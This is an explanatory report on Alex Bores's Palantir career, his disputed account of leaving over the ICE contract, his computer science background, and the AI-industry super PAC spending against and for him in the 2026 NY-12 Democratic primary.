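# Alex Bores's Palantir and computer science background in the 2026 race for New York's 12th District

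## The candidate, the primary and the groups that spent on it

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th Congressional District (NY-12), in Manhattan. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. During the campaign, a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, paid for an ad urging Manhattan Democrats not to elect him because of that job. The super PAC's backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. In the CNN report *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, Wright remarked on the oddity that some of the money behind the ad came from the industry it attacked.

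Leading the Future, the network behind the ad, opposes state laws that restrict artificial intelligence (AI). Its money comes from AI investors and executives, who had not come together over immigration. Bores had sponsored one of the most far-reaching of these laws, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. He responded to the ad by saying that he had quit Palantir over its ICE contract, and he presented his technical career as his qualification to regulate AI. On June 23, 2026, he finished second in the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had also supported the RAISE Act.

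### The district and the field

Bores was 35 at the time of the primary. He grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side and has represented it in the Assembly since January 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, and before entering politics he worked at Palantir and then at two smaller technology companies. By his own account, he was the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win office at any level in New York State. He entered the congressional race in October 2025.

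The seat was open because Jerry Nadler, a Democrat first elected to the House in 1992, had decided not to run again. NY-12 covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is among the wealthiest and most Democratic districts in the country, according to the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). In 2024 Nadler beat his Republican opponent 80% to 19%. The Democratic primary therefore effectively decides who goes to Congress, so anyone buying ads there has to persuade Democrats.

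Eight candidates ran. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* gives four of them as the leaders in polling, fundraising and local press attention as of April. Besides Bores they were:

- Micah Lasher, who won his Assembly seat in 2024 after working for Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, 2026.
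- George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who co-founded the Lincoln Project, a group opposed to President Donald Trump.
- Jack Schlossberg, a writer and social media personality, and a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

Nichols (2026) judged in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, an article in *The Nation*, that Bores and Lasher had pulled somewhat ahead by mid-June. Lasher had endorsements from Bloomberg and Nadler and the support of many of the district's influential Democratic clubs.

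The candidates agreed on most issues. The journalist Ron Kampeas, quoted by Ballotpedia, observed that many relied on personal stories to stand out in a field broadly united on making New York affordable and resisting Trump. The two front-runners, Bores and Lasher, both supported regulating AI. Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building new data centers. Because the candidates differed so little on policy, their backgrounds mattered a great deal, including Bores's five years at Palantir.

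Palantir sells software that governments and businesses use to combine and search large sets of data. Many Democrats object to the company because ICE is a customer and because its chief executive, Alex Karp, and co-founder Peter Thiel have each given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Republican committees.

By early 2026 ICE's operations in New York City had provoked an outcry on the left, and Democrats elsewhere were already treating any tie to Palantir as a liability. Wright describes a debate in the Illinois Senate primary in which Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, attacked Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi for accepting just over $29,000 since 2015 from Palantir's chief technology officer. Krishnamoorthi replied that he had given the money to migrant rights groups. In Colorado, where Palantir had its headquarters, Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow had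 accepted donations from the company's employees for years, and both now promised to give tens of thousands of dollars to immigrants' rights groups. These episodes are evidence that politicians feared their voters' reaction, but they don't measure what voters in NY-12 thought. Still, Bores had worked at Palantir, while the other three men had only taken donations from people there, and he was running in a more Democratic place than Illinois or Colorado.

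### What a super PAC may do

Federal law limits what a donor may give to a candidate but not independent expenditures, which are payments for ads that support or oppose a candidate, made without any campaign's involvement. Super PACs exist to make these payments. They may take unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other political committees, according to *Political Action Committees (PACs)* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. They may not give any of that money to a candidate or a party, as the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains.

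The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations as prohibited donors. Palantir sells to federal agencies, so the company could not lawfully have paid for the campaign against Bores, but one of its founders was free to contribute his own money. He, rather than Palantir, backed the super PAC Leading the Future. CNN corrected Wright's report to say that no current Palantir executives are among the group's donors.

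The other main restriction is on coordination. Under the test in the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, an ad counts as coordinated, and so falls under the contribution limits, only if it meets three conditions together:

1. Someone other than the campaign paid for it.
2. Its content is of a kind the rules cover, such as a call to elect or defeat a candidate, or a mention of a House candidate in that candidate's district within 90 days of the election.
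3. The payer and a campaign had some relevant contact. The campaign might have asked for the ad, for instance, or helped to decide its content or timing, or discussed its own plans with the payer in substance.

Most of the contact rules do not apply to information from public sources, such as the image of Bores's LinkedIn page in the Palantir ad.

These rules don't require a super PAC to mention the issue its donors care about. An independent expenditure must "expressly advocate" the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, and the FEC recognizes two ways of doing so. The ad can use explicit words, such as "defeat" beside a candidate's name or photograph, or it can carry a message that a reasonable person could only take as a call to elect or defeat the candidate. The FEC says the author's intent is irrelevant, and neither test depends on why the payer wants the candidate to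 win or lose.

The Palantir ad had to carry a notice naming Think Big as the committee that paid for it and stating that no candidate authorized it. Think Big is Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races. To find the AI investors, a viewer would have to look up Think Big's FEC filings, see that the money came from Leading the Future, and then look up Leading the Future's filings.

Both sides of the AI fight used this freedom. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that the AI-funded ones often didn't mention AI. Think Big promoted a Democrat in Utah as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican counterpart promoted a candidate in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First, the main network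 on the other side, also adjusted its tone on Trump to suit its audience.

Leading the Future probably attacked Bores over ICE because that argument was much easier to make to Manhattan Democrats in the winter of 2026 than one against AI regulation. Polls find distrust of AI in both parties, and in a 2025 Gallup survey 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Accusing Bores of regulating AI too strictly meant arguing against that majority. The group's first ad against him, in late 2025, did criticize his positions on AI regulation, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

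### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began work in August 2025. In its launch announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised more than $100 million and named its first supporters: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

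Leading the Future's two leaders come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for much of the Republican leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. The group passes most of its money to Think Big for Democratic races and to American Mission for Republican ones. Koltai found that each had received $20 million of the roughly $52 million the group had paid out by the start of November 2026. The announcement also included plans for nonprofits that would develop policy, score legislators and respond to critics.

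Two sources supplied nearly all of the $50.8 million that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised in 2025, so the announcement was generous in calling the group a coalition of the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the gifts of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, at $12.5 million each. Wright attributes the same $25 million to their firm, and another $25 million to the Brockmans. That leaves less than $1 million from all other donors that year, including Lonsdale. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million early in 2026, and by November the Brockmans, the firm and its founders had given $125 million in total.

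The model was Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections and that Vlasto had advised. NOTUS reports that the crypto industry spent more than $130 million through super PACs that year and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio; Congress later passed crypto legislation that the industry wanted. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and rewarding friends in both parties. Public Citizen, a nonprofit that monitors campaign finance, calls such committees "corporate supremacist" super PACs.

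Leading the Future says it wants a single national policy on AI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its main goal is to elect candidates of both parties who support federal rules, so that companies do not face different rules in each state. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS that the group would back leaders who would establish "a clear, consistent national framework" and help the country to "win the race against China". In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Moffatt and Vlasto said that Bores's legislation would "handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead on AI, and that bills like the RAISE Act limit economic growth and undermine national security. The claim about the whole country has some logic, because a company that offers one model everywhere cannot easily make it comply with New York's rules only for New Yorkers. A strict law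 in one large state can therefore become the standard for every state.

Companies seeking light regulation had twice asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules and failed both times. Trump's proposed framework would also bar states from making their own rules, to leave room for a national standard. But Brown and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Congress had done little to write one, and that the industry remained essentially unregulated at the federal level. Critics conclude that the push for "one national framework" would leave the industry without any framework for at least some years. Bores described the other side's position as "No one should regulate this at all", and compared the $100 million to a venture capital investment that could return trillions.

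That description goes further than the record supports. Leading the Future says it favors regulation led by Congress, and three Democrats it endorsed in May 2026 had all said that AI needs regulating. But a group risks little by supporting regulation in Congress while Congress is passing none, and the RAISE Act, which it opposed, was a law that states could enact. Several advocacy organizations were unpersuaded, and in April they wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to refuse the super PAC's support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

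Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025. By mid-June it had spent $7.6 million against him through Think Big, while groups partly funded by the AI company Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had spent more than that to support him. According to Sledge, the two AI networks ultimately spent $21.3 million on the race, over two-fifths of their spending on congressional primaries in 2026.

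The spending is easier to understand as a warning to other legislators than as an attempt to change one vote in Congress. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that such a liberal district was an odd place for Trump-friendly donors to invest. Lasher, the likeliest beneficiary, had also supported the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said of the outcome, "We win either way." Bores himself saw the spending as a warning, and said it would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from trying to regulate the industry. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, was more optimistic. On the day the news broke, it congratulated Bores on becoming the first target and predicted that the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

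## Bores at Palantir, 2014 to 2019

Bores joined Palantir in November 2014, at 24, and left in March 2019. He started as a data scientist and ended as one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*. ICE was a Palantir customer before he arrived and remained one after he left. Bores says that he never worked on the ICE contract and that he quit because of it. His known projects fit the first claim. His reason for quitting is harder to establish, because nearly all the evidence comes from Bores and his campaign or from Palantir executives he has criticized.

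### Work for federal agencies

Before Palantir, Bores worked at Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that prepares expert witnesses and economic models for trials. He explained his move to Palantir in April 2026 on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026). He said that, as a Democrat who believed in government, he felt obliged to help prove that it could work. During the Obama administration, Palantir told recruits that its software would make government more capable while protecting privacy and civil liberties. Karp, the chief executive, told them that fascism grows when a government fails to provide for its citizens, so helping government deliver was a way to prevent it. By Bores's account, Karp firmly supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and employees' political donations went heavily to Democrats.

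For much of Palantir's work in those years, engineers had to go to an agency and connect its separate databases by hand. Bores told Klein that the company saw this data integration as the real source of value and was "aggressively anti-A.I." because it regarded AI as marketing. His own work did not involve generative AI, so his years at Palantir taught him a good deal about how federal agencies use data and software, but not much about the kind of AI he later set out to regulate.

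The project Bores describes in most detail was for the Justice Department. Under Loretta Lynch, Barack Obama's last attorney general, he led work examining large banks' role in the Great Recession. In the New York Editorial Board's interview *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (May 2026), he said this work had helped to recover $20 billion for taxpayers. He did not say how much of that depended on Palantir's software rather than the department's lawyers. He also worked with the department to shut down "pill mills", businesses that fraudulently distribute opioids. He worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on tracking epidemics and with Veterans Affairs on staffing its hospitals.

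East Side Feed's *One-time Exec at Controversial Tech Giant Enters Dem Assembly Race*, from Bores's first Assembly campaign in 2022, reports that he built software to help the government defend itself after a foreign power, which the outlet identified as China, compromised millions of security clearances, including his own. For his last two years his title was US government lead, and his job was commercial as well as technical. He focused on strategic partnerships, worked with other companies on better prices for the services they sold to agencies, and brought in another contractor for the CDC project.

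Bores also had his first known dispute over immigration on the Justice Department project. The contract limited the work to three types of case, and Palantir and the department had to agree on each. After Trump took office in January 2017, Bores met the department's new leaders and asked what they wanted to prioritize. He told Klein that they first proposed the opioid epidemic and then violent crime, and that he agreed to both, provided the inclusion of violent crime was not "a dog whistle". Their third choice was civil immigration, the body of law under which the government deports people, and he refused. He said he had the authority to do so as project lead, and that the project did no immigration work while he was there.

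City & State published a shorter version of the same story from Alyssa Cass, his congressional campaign's spokesperson. Neither account includes confirmation from the Justice Department or the text of the contract. In the story, the opioid work was a priority of Trump's appointees, and Bores continued to serve them. This is not entirely flattering to him, which makes the story slightly more credible.

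### The patent

Bores is also named on a Palantir patent, which his opponents could cite as evidence that he built technology for the company rather than only managing projects. News coverage dates the patent to 2018. Patent Leaderboard's *Alexander Bores*, a page in a database of inventors, lists two patents titled "Multi-database document search system architecture", one granted in December 2021 and the other in April 2023. The 2018 date may be when Palantir first applied.

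The later of the two patents, *Multi-database document search system architecture* by Schwartz, Bores and colleagues (2023), has 17 inventors and belongs to Palantir. The company filed the application in November 2021, more than two years after Bores left. It probably extends the earlier patent, which has the same title and number of inventors, and so probably covers work from his time there.

The title describes a system for searching documents in several databases, which many organizations could use. Bores's campaign said that Palantir used the software for a Justice Department contract and not for ICE, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*. The campaign said the software was meant to read big banks' "loan tapes," which are files that list the loans in a portfolio and the details of each.

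This explanation fits what Bores has said about the bank investigations, but the patent can't confirm it. The patent names 17 inventors but does not show how much each contributed or which customers received the resulting software. Connecting the invention to ICE, or ruling that out, would require Palantir's own technical records.

### What Palantir built for ICE

Bores's account of the ICE contract depends on distinguishing two of the agency's divisions. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates cross-border crimes such as drug smuggling, human trafficking and money laundering. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) finds, arrests and deports people, usually under civil rather than criminal law. Bores describes HSI as Palantir's original customer and ERO as the division most people think of as ICE.

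Palantir built FALCON, which lets HSI agents search and analyze large quantities of data, and Investigative Case Management (ICM), where agents build and store their case files. Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet* calls ICM the narrower system but notes that it often feeds data into FALCON. Most of the argument over Palantir and deportations during Bores's time there concerned ICM.

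In 2014, the year Bores joined Palantir, ICE awarded the company a $41 million contract to build and maintain ICM. The figure comes from government funding records that reporters analyzed for The Intercept's *Palantir Provides the Engine for Donald Trump's Deportation Machine* (2017). ICE described the system as "mission critical" and required it to let at least 10,000 users search tens of millions of records at the same time. It was due to be fully operational by September 2017.

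ICM replaced part of a system that the US Customs Service had developed in 1987. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016) explains how the new one works:

1. An agent opens a case file and adds records about its subjects, which may be people, businesses, vehicles, vessels, aircraft or other things.
2. The agent links those records to one another and to documents such as arrest reports. If the same person turns up in two investigations, the links reveal it.
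3. When the agent runs a search, a component called the Interface Hub sends the query to other government databases and returns the results. The agent can then import or copy them into the file.
4. Another component stores telephone records, usually obtained by subpoena. They cover who contacted whom, but not what anyone said.
5. Once every 24 hours, a data warehouse passes case material from ICM to FALCON.

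The Interface Hub let ICM do much more than store files. The Intercept found that users could reach intelligence platforms belonging to the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FBI, among others. A search could return a person's schooling, relatives, employer, phone records, immigration history, biometric traits, and home and work addresses. Agents could also consult records on foreign students and border crossings. ICM could hold information on US citizens too, because they can face criminal prosecution.

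In May 2014, ICE officials met with companies bidding for the contract and presented an imaginary case to show what they wanted. In it, border officers stop a driver who is carrying contraband and call in an HSI agent. The agent looks the driver up in ICM and finds his vehicle, business dealings, earlier arrests and previous crossings. Under questioning, the driver says he was working for a man he knows only by a nickname. ICM identifies this man from a tattoo in its records. The agent builds a case against the suspect, and the file remains available to investigators after the case closes.

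That is the kind of criminal investigation HSI was supposed to conduct, and HSI agents were the system's main users. But the Department of Homeland Security also gave ERO access. ERO officers used ICM to manage immigration cases they were presenting for criminal prosecution. They kept their civil cases, including ordinary deportations, in a different database, but could search ICM for information to use in them. Some ICE lawyers, whose work included representing the government in deportation proceedings, had read-only access. By default, every user could see every record, although agents could restrict access to sensitive investigations.

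The officers who carried out deportations could look people up in ICM, though it was not the system that ran them. It would therefore be wrong to describe ICM as a system for investigating traffickers and smugglers that had nothing to do with deportations.

The date ERO gained this access casts doubt on Bores's account. He told Klein that the contract had covered uncontroversial work under Obama, such as fighting trafficking, and that the Trump administration tried to change this in 2017 by getting access for ERO. Cass told City & State much the same. The Intercept did find evidence of a change, as hundreds of pages of funding records from 2014 did not mention ERO. But the Department of Homeland Security's assessment, which refers to ERO repeatedly and covers searches for civil cases, is dated June 16, 2016, seven months before Obama left office.

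ERO's access was therefore planned before Trump won the election. The policy that ERO enforced changed in 2017, under a president who had promised to deport millions of people. The Intercept notes that HSI had already been behind some of the most disputed workplace immigration raids of the Obama years.

Bores may not have known when ERO gained access. He had no clearance for the project, and he told Klein that employees in his position couldn't always see what was going on. Many people inside and outside Palantir began paying attention to the contract only after Trump's election, when it seemed likely to matter far more. Still, his account places ERO's access under the wrong president, and the error happens to make Palantir's earlier work for ICE look better than it was.

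Palantir also distinguished between the two divisions, saying early in Trump's first term that it would work with HSI but not with ERO, according to City & State. The Intercept's report of March 2, 2017 undermined that assurance by showing that ERO could use ICM. Within about two weeks, dozens of people had protested Palantir's work for ICE outside Peter Thiel's home in San Francisco, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (2017). By August, the privacy group EPIC was seeking the contracts and training materials through a freedom of information request. It alleged that ICM and FALCON connected personal data across the government in ways that often violated the federal Privacy Act.

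Hundreds of Palantir employees reportedly signed a petition to end the company's ICE contract, according to East Side Feed. The petition failed, and ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after Bores left.

### Whether ICE used products he worked on

An employee could stay off the ICE contract and still have helped ICE by building software that it also used or by helping to sell that software. In January 2026, when Bores was threatening legal action over an ad by Leading the Future, the group's Josh Vlasto demanded that Bores disclose whether products or services he had worked on "were used in the company's relationship with ICE". The campaign replied that neither his work nor the patent had overlapped with the ICE contract. Except for the patent, the reply didn't address whether Palantir had reused anything from his assignments.

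The software Palantir supplied to ICE and the Justice Department probably overlapped to some extent. According to Wikipedia, Palantir serves its many customers with a handful of main platforms, including Gotham and Foundry. The Department of Homeland Security describes ICM as "built on a customized platform", which suggests that Palantir adapted a general product for ICE, though the phrase does not identify the product. If ICE and the Justice Department used versions of the same platform, an improvement made for one could have reached the other.

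How much Bores could have contributed to a shared platform depends on the kind of work he did. In *Reflections on Palantir*, a former employee who writes as nabeelqu says the company had "forward deployed" engineers, who worked with customers and often in their offices, and a separate team that developed the core product and rarely visited customers. Bores led projects for particular agencies, which sounds much closer to forward deployed work. Most of that work consists of connecting one customer's data and adapting the software to its needs, and little of it would be useful to ICE.

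The patent suggests that he also contributed to something with wider uses. But he was one of 17 inventors, and his campaign has specifically denied that the software went to ICE. In 2022 he told East Side Feed that none of the work he knew of had combined data from different customers, and that each agency used data it already had access to. This is relevant to privacy, but it doesn't settle whether ICE used the software, because two agencies can run the same software without sharing any data.

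His commercial role is harder to separate from ICE. Bores told Klein that he focused on the "federal civilian side" of Palantir's business. ICE is a civilian agency, so that description does not exclude it. He relies instead on his statement that he was never cleared for its projects. As US government lead, he helped run a federal business whose customers included ICE. Better prices and partnerships might have strengthened that whole business. But if that counts as helping ICE, most people who worked on Palantir's federal contracts also helped it, including those who signed the petition.

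None of this is evidence for the claim in Think Big's ads that Bores built or sold ICE's software. But his statement that he "never did any of that work" describes only his own assignments, and it could be true even if ICE benefited from a product he had helped to improve.

### His account of leaving

When Bores entered the Assembly race in 2022, he told East Side Feed that he had left Palantir over its ICE contract. He said he had objected to the work internally. "I quit when they made the decision to renew," he said, because Palantir would not include the safeguards he had recommended. He can't have invented this explanation in response to ads from the super PAC Leading the Future, which did not exist until 2025.

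He already had a political reason to make the statement. He was seeking Democratic votes in Manhattan, and his rivals included a refugee advocate and a former deputy commissioner of the Mayor's Office of Immigrant Affairs. East Side Feed put his former employer in its headline. The statement also came three years after the event. An email or a message to a friend from early 2019 would be much better evidence of what he was thinking then.

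Bores later told Klein that the safeguards employees wanted included a ban on deportation work in the ICE contract, and that they asked why Palantir could not add one when it had similar protections elsewhere. His own example is the Justice Department contract, which he said allowed Palantir to turn down a type of case. If he is right, he was asking for something the company had already agreed to with another part of the government, and he knew from experience that it worked. His refusal in 2017 would also show that he objected to this kind of work two years before he left. It is probably the best evidence for his account, but it rests on his word and his campaign's.

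Cass told City & State that Bores had put principle ahead of "career advancement and lucrative compensation" by passing up an offer of stock options and declining to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The claim about the agreement is plausible. Palantir requires former employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, according to WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They’re the Bad Guys*, yet Bores has criticized the company freely, telling the New York Editorial Board that its leaders had sided with "a fascist regime". A non-disclosure agreement covers information rather than criticism, but someone bound by either kind of agreement might have been more careful.

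The stock options are weaker evidence of his motive. City & State doesn't give their number or value. More importantly, people who leave a company usually give up whatever it would have paid them to stay, whatever their reason for leaving. The offer suggests that Palantir wanted to keep him, which helps him a little but doesn't show why he left.

Several facts complicate his account. The most awkward is that he stayed at Palantir for two years after The Intercept's report. He held his most senior post, US government lead, for almost exactly that period, amid protests outside the company and an internal petition. When City & State asked how he had objected, he mentioned conversations with colleagues but did not elaborate.

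The delay has a reasonable explanation. A contract is easiest to change when it comes up for renewal, so an employee who wanted safeguards had a reason to wait and argue for them. Bores says there were many internal conversations about what ICE was doing with the software, and that he made plans to quit only when executives made clear they would renew without restrictions. Cass also said that Bores began planning to leave once it was clear that Palantir would let ERO use its software for deportations. The renewal explanation fits the dates better, because by Cass's standard he could have left in 2017, when The Intercept published the relevant facts.

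Even so, Bores left in March 2019 and the renewal came in August. His 2022 statement that he quit "when they made the decision to renew" is accurate only if Palantir's executives had decided at least five months in advance, which is quite possible for a large government contract. Cass said more cautiously that Bores had thought the renewal was likely. The two accounts leave it unclear whether he knew of a decision when he resigned or only expected one.

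He also had another job waiting at Merlon.ai, an AI company that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks and, according to Cass, had no government contracts. This doesn't count for much against him, since people who resign on principle still need an income, and a company without government work would be a natural choice for someone unhappy about ICE. But he gave up less than someone who quit with nothing arranged. Bores told Klein that he had been interviewing for many months before he had an offer, so he had probably decided to leave by some point in 2018.

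### The Bloomberg report

In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) gave a different account of his last days at the company. It opened with his statement that he had quit over moral objections to the ICE work, and noted how important this was to his campaign. Klein summarized the rest when he questioned Bores in April. According to Klein, Bloomberg reported that human resources had warned Bores about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker shortly before he left, by Klein's recollection five days before. Klein said it also reported that Bores had said in his exit interview that he was leaving because he was burned out and the job involved too much travel.

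These are allegations about a private personnel matter. Neither Klein's summary nor Bores's answer mentions a finding by a court, regulator or outside investigator.

Bores acknowledged that someone who disliked a story he told had reported it to human resources. He told Klein the story was about something that happened at work, when a paper-goods manufacturer's marketing staff gave a presentation on how people use tissues. Human resources spoke to him once, he said, and dropped the matter immediately. He denied that there had been a sexual harassment claim, that the company had disciplined him, or that there was any file or letter. He confirmed to Klein that the complaint was about something he had said, rather than something he had done to a colleague.

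Both accounts include a complaint about a remark and a conversation with human resources, but they differ over whether the conversation amounted to a warning. Klein said he also understood Bloomberg's story to be about something Bores had said. However, Klein was a sympathetic interviewer who praised Bores's record and ideas at the start of the program, and he produced no documents that would settle the disagreement.

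Bores is much more likely to have decided to leave before anyone complained than because of the complaint. If the conversation took place about five days before he left, leaving because of it would have meant finding a new job within the week. City & State had already reported in January that he lined up the Merlon job before leaving, so he did not invent that detail to answer Bloomberg.

The exit interview is more relevant because it concerns the reasons he gave at the time, but the source is a problem. Bores said he asked to see the notes, and that Bloomberg's reporter told him she did not have them and had only heard about them from Palantir executives. He accused those executives of attacking him because he had criticized the company and wanted to regulate AI. They had a motive to discredit him, and he had a motive to give the more admirable reason for resigning. He told Klein that he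 had brought up ICE many times, but did not say whether he had also mentioned burnout or travel.

It would not be surprising if Bores had tired of the travel. By nabeelqu's account, Palantir's customer-facing engineers typically spent three or four days a week at a customer's offices. Someone can be tired of travel and also object to a contract, and may prefer to give the less contentious reason in an exit interview. If Palantir's description of the notes is accurate, ICE was probably not his only reason for leaving, and he may have made the decision sound simpler than it was, but that would not mean he had never objected to the contract.

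Bores told Klein that several current Palantir employees had confirmed hearing him speak up about ICE. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* describes some staff as unhappy enough about the ads to talk to reporters. Accounts from colleagues who heard him would support his statement that he objected internally, but those colleagues could not know whether he would have stayed if the contract had been different.

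Bores also said that a year after he left, Palantir emailed and called him, "begging me to come back". Those emails, if he still has them, would be a good reason to doubt that the company considered the complaint serious. They would also suggest that in 2020 Palantir either did not think he had left in disgust or did not mind.

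## From a computer science degree to an AI safety law, 2019 to 2025

Palantir hired Bores as a data scientist, and he left in March 2019, before he earned the computer science degree he later put at the center of his campaigns. He received that degree, a master's from the Georgia Institute of Technology, in 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores*, which relies on information he supplied in 2022. His first degree, from Cornell in 2013, was in industrial relations and economics.

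### His degrees and later jobs

Bores traces his choice of first degree to his father's union. In 1998 his father's employer locked out its broadcast technicians, and Bores, who turned eight that year, joined the picket line. He called this "the best education I ever got" in *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2025). As a student at Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, he helped run a campaign against Nike, which had refused severance pay to 1,800 workers in Honduras. Cornell and other universities canceled contracts with Nike, which paid the workers $1.5 million in 2010.

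At Georgia Tech, Bores specialized in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers build today's large AI models this way, so his degree is more relevant to AI regulation than his work at Palantir was. But he finished it about two years before ChatGPT came out, so he would have had to learn about the systems he now regulates mostly on his own.

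He probably studied online. Georgia Tech is in Atlanta, and he held full-time jobs elsewhere in the years before he graduated. Since 2014 the university has offered an online version of its computer science master's that many students take while working. His campaign biographies give the degree and the university but not the format.

After Palantir he spent about a year at Merlon Intelligence, the anti-money-laundering company, where he ran the commercial division and was acting general manager. From 2020 to 2022 he worked at Promise, a start-up that helps local governments and utilities offer relief and interest-free payment plans to people who owe them money. He was head of customer success and later president of its transportation and tax practice. He told East Side Feed that during the pandemic he had worked with four states to help 50,000 people keep their heat and water on.

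These were management jobs. *Alex Bores*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, describes him as a former software engineer, and he may well have written software in some of his jobs, but his titles after 2019 don't show it. The clearest example of his own programming is the code he wrote as a volunteer, while serving as a Democratic district leader, a local party post, to add the Roosevelt Island Tram's schedule to online maps.

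In *Alex Bores*, a June 2026 article for The Nation, Bores (2026) said he had spent "nearly a decade in the tech industry" before running for the Assembly. He joined Palantir in November 2014 and entered the race in March 2022, seven years and four months later. Counting until he took his seat gives just over eight years. The total gets closer to a decade only if it includes his time at Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm. "More than seven years" would be accurate. Palantir accounts for well over half of that time, so he could hardly campaign on his experience in technology without also campaigning on Palantir.

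### The 2022 Assembly race

In his first campaign, in 2022, Bores talked more readily about his projects at Palantir than about the company itself. In his answers to Ballotpedia's candidate survey, he described "a career in government technology" and listed work with the Justice Department on violent crime in New York, cybersecurity software and pandemic relief, but didn't name Palantir. The violent crime work was probably the assignment he had accepted from Trump's appointees in 2017. It suited his campaign, in which he also told voters that his grandfather had been a police officer and that public safety came first.

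East Side Feed asked Bores about Palantir and ICE, but Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He’s Tackled Tech* (2022), published less than two weeks later, did not mention Palantir and presented his technical career as his main distinction. It listed the tram project, the pandemic work and Foresight Partners, a nonprofit he had founded after foreign interference in the 2016 election to train political campaigns in cybersecurity. Bores told the paper that technology and government could share a "focus on results and accountability". Run for Something's *Alex Bores*, an endorsement from a group that supports young progressive candidates, also introduced him as an engineer.

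Before he focused on AI, Bores wanted a digital privacy act like those in California and Virginia, which would require companies to tell customers how they share data and let people delete it when they leave a service. He told East Side Feed that New Yorkers needed protection from companies that combine data and build large datasets, which is close to what Palantir's software helps its customers do.

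Bores won the Democratic primary on the Upper East Side on June 28, 2022, with 3,207 votes, or 28.6%, finishing 439 votes ahead of Adam Roberts. Five names were on the ballot, although one candidate had unofficially withdrawn. The local press had already reported Bores's connection to Palantir and to ICE, but most voters had probably never heard of it. With the vote split so many ways, the result can't show whether Palantir reduced his support.

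### The claims to be first and second

Bores's best-known claim about his degree became broader over time. In 2022 he said he would be the first Democrat "in Albany", meaning in state government, with a computer science degree. 314 Action, a group that backs scientists for office, makes a narrower claim on its page *Alex Bores*, that he was the first Democratic computer scientist elected to the Assembly. In December 2025 he told The Cornell Daily Sun that he was the first Democrat with the degree elected in New York State "at any level", which he called "10 percent cool and 90 percent horrifying".

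The broadest version of the claim is hard to verify because New York elects thousands of people to town boards, county legislatures, school boards and judgeships, and no public register lists what they studied. Even the claim about Albany depends on what every earlier Democrat in state office studied, including colleagues such as Carrie Woerner, who joined the Assembly eight years before Bores. It also depends on whether degrees in related subjects count. The claim may be true, since few legislators of either party have technical degrees, but Bores cited no survey of past officeholders when he made it.

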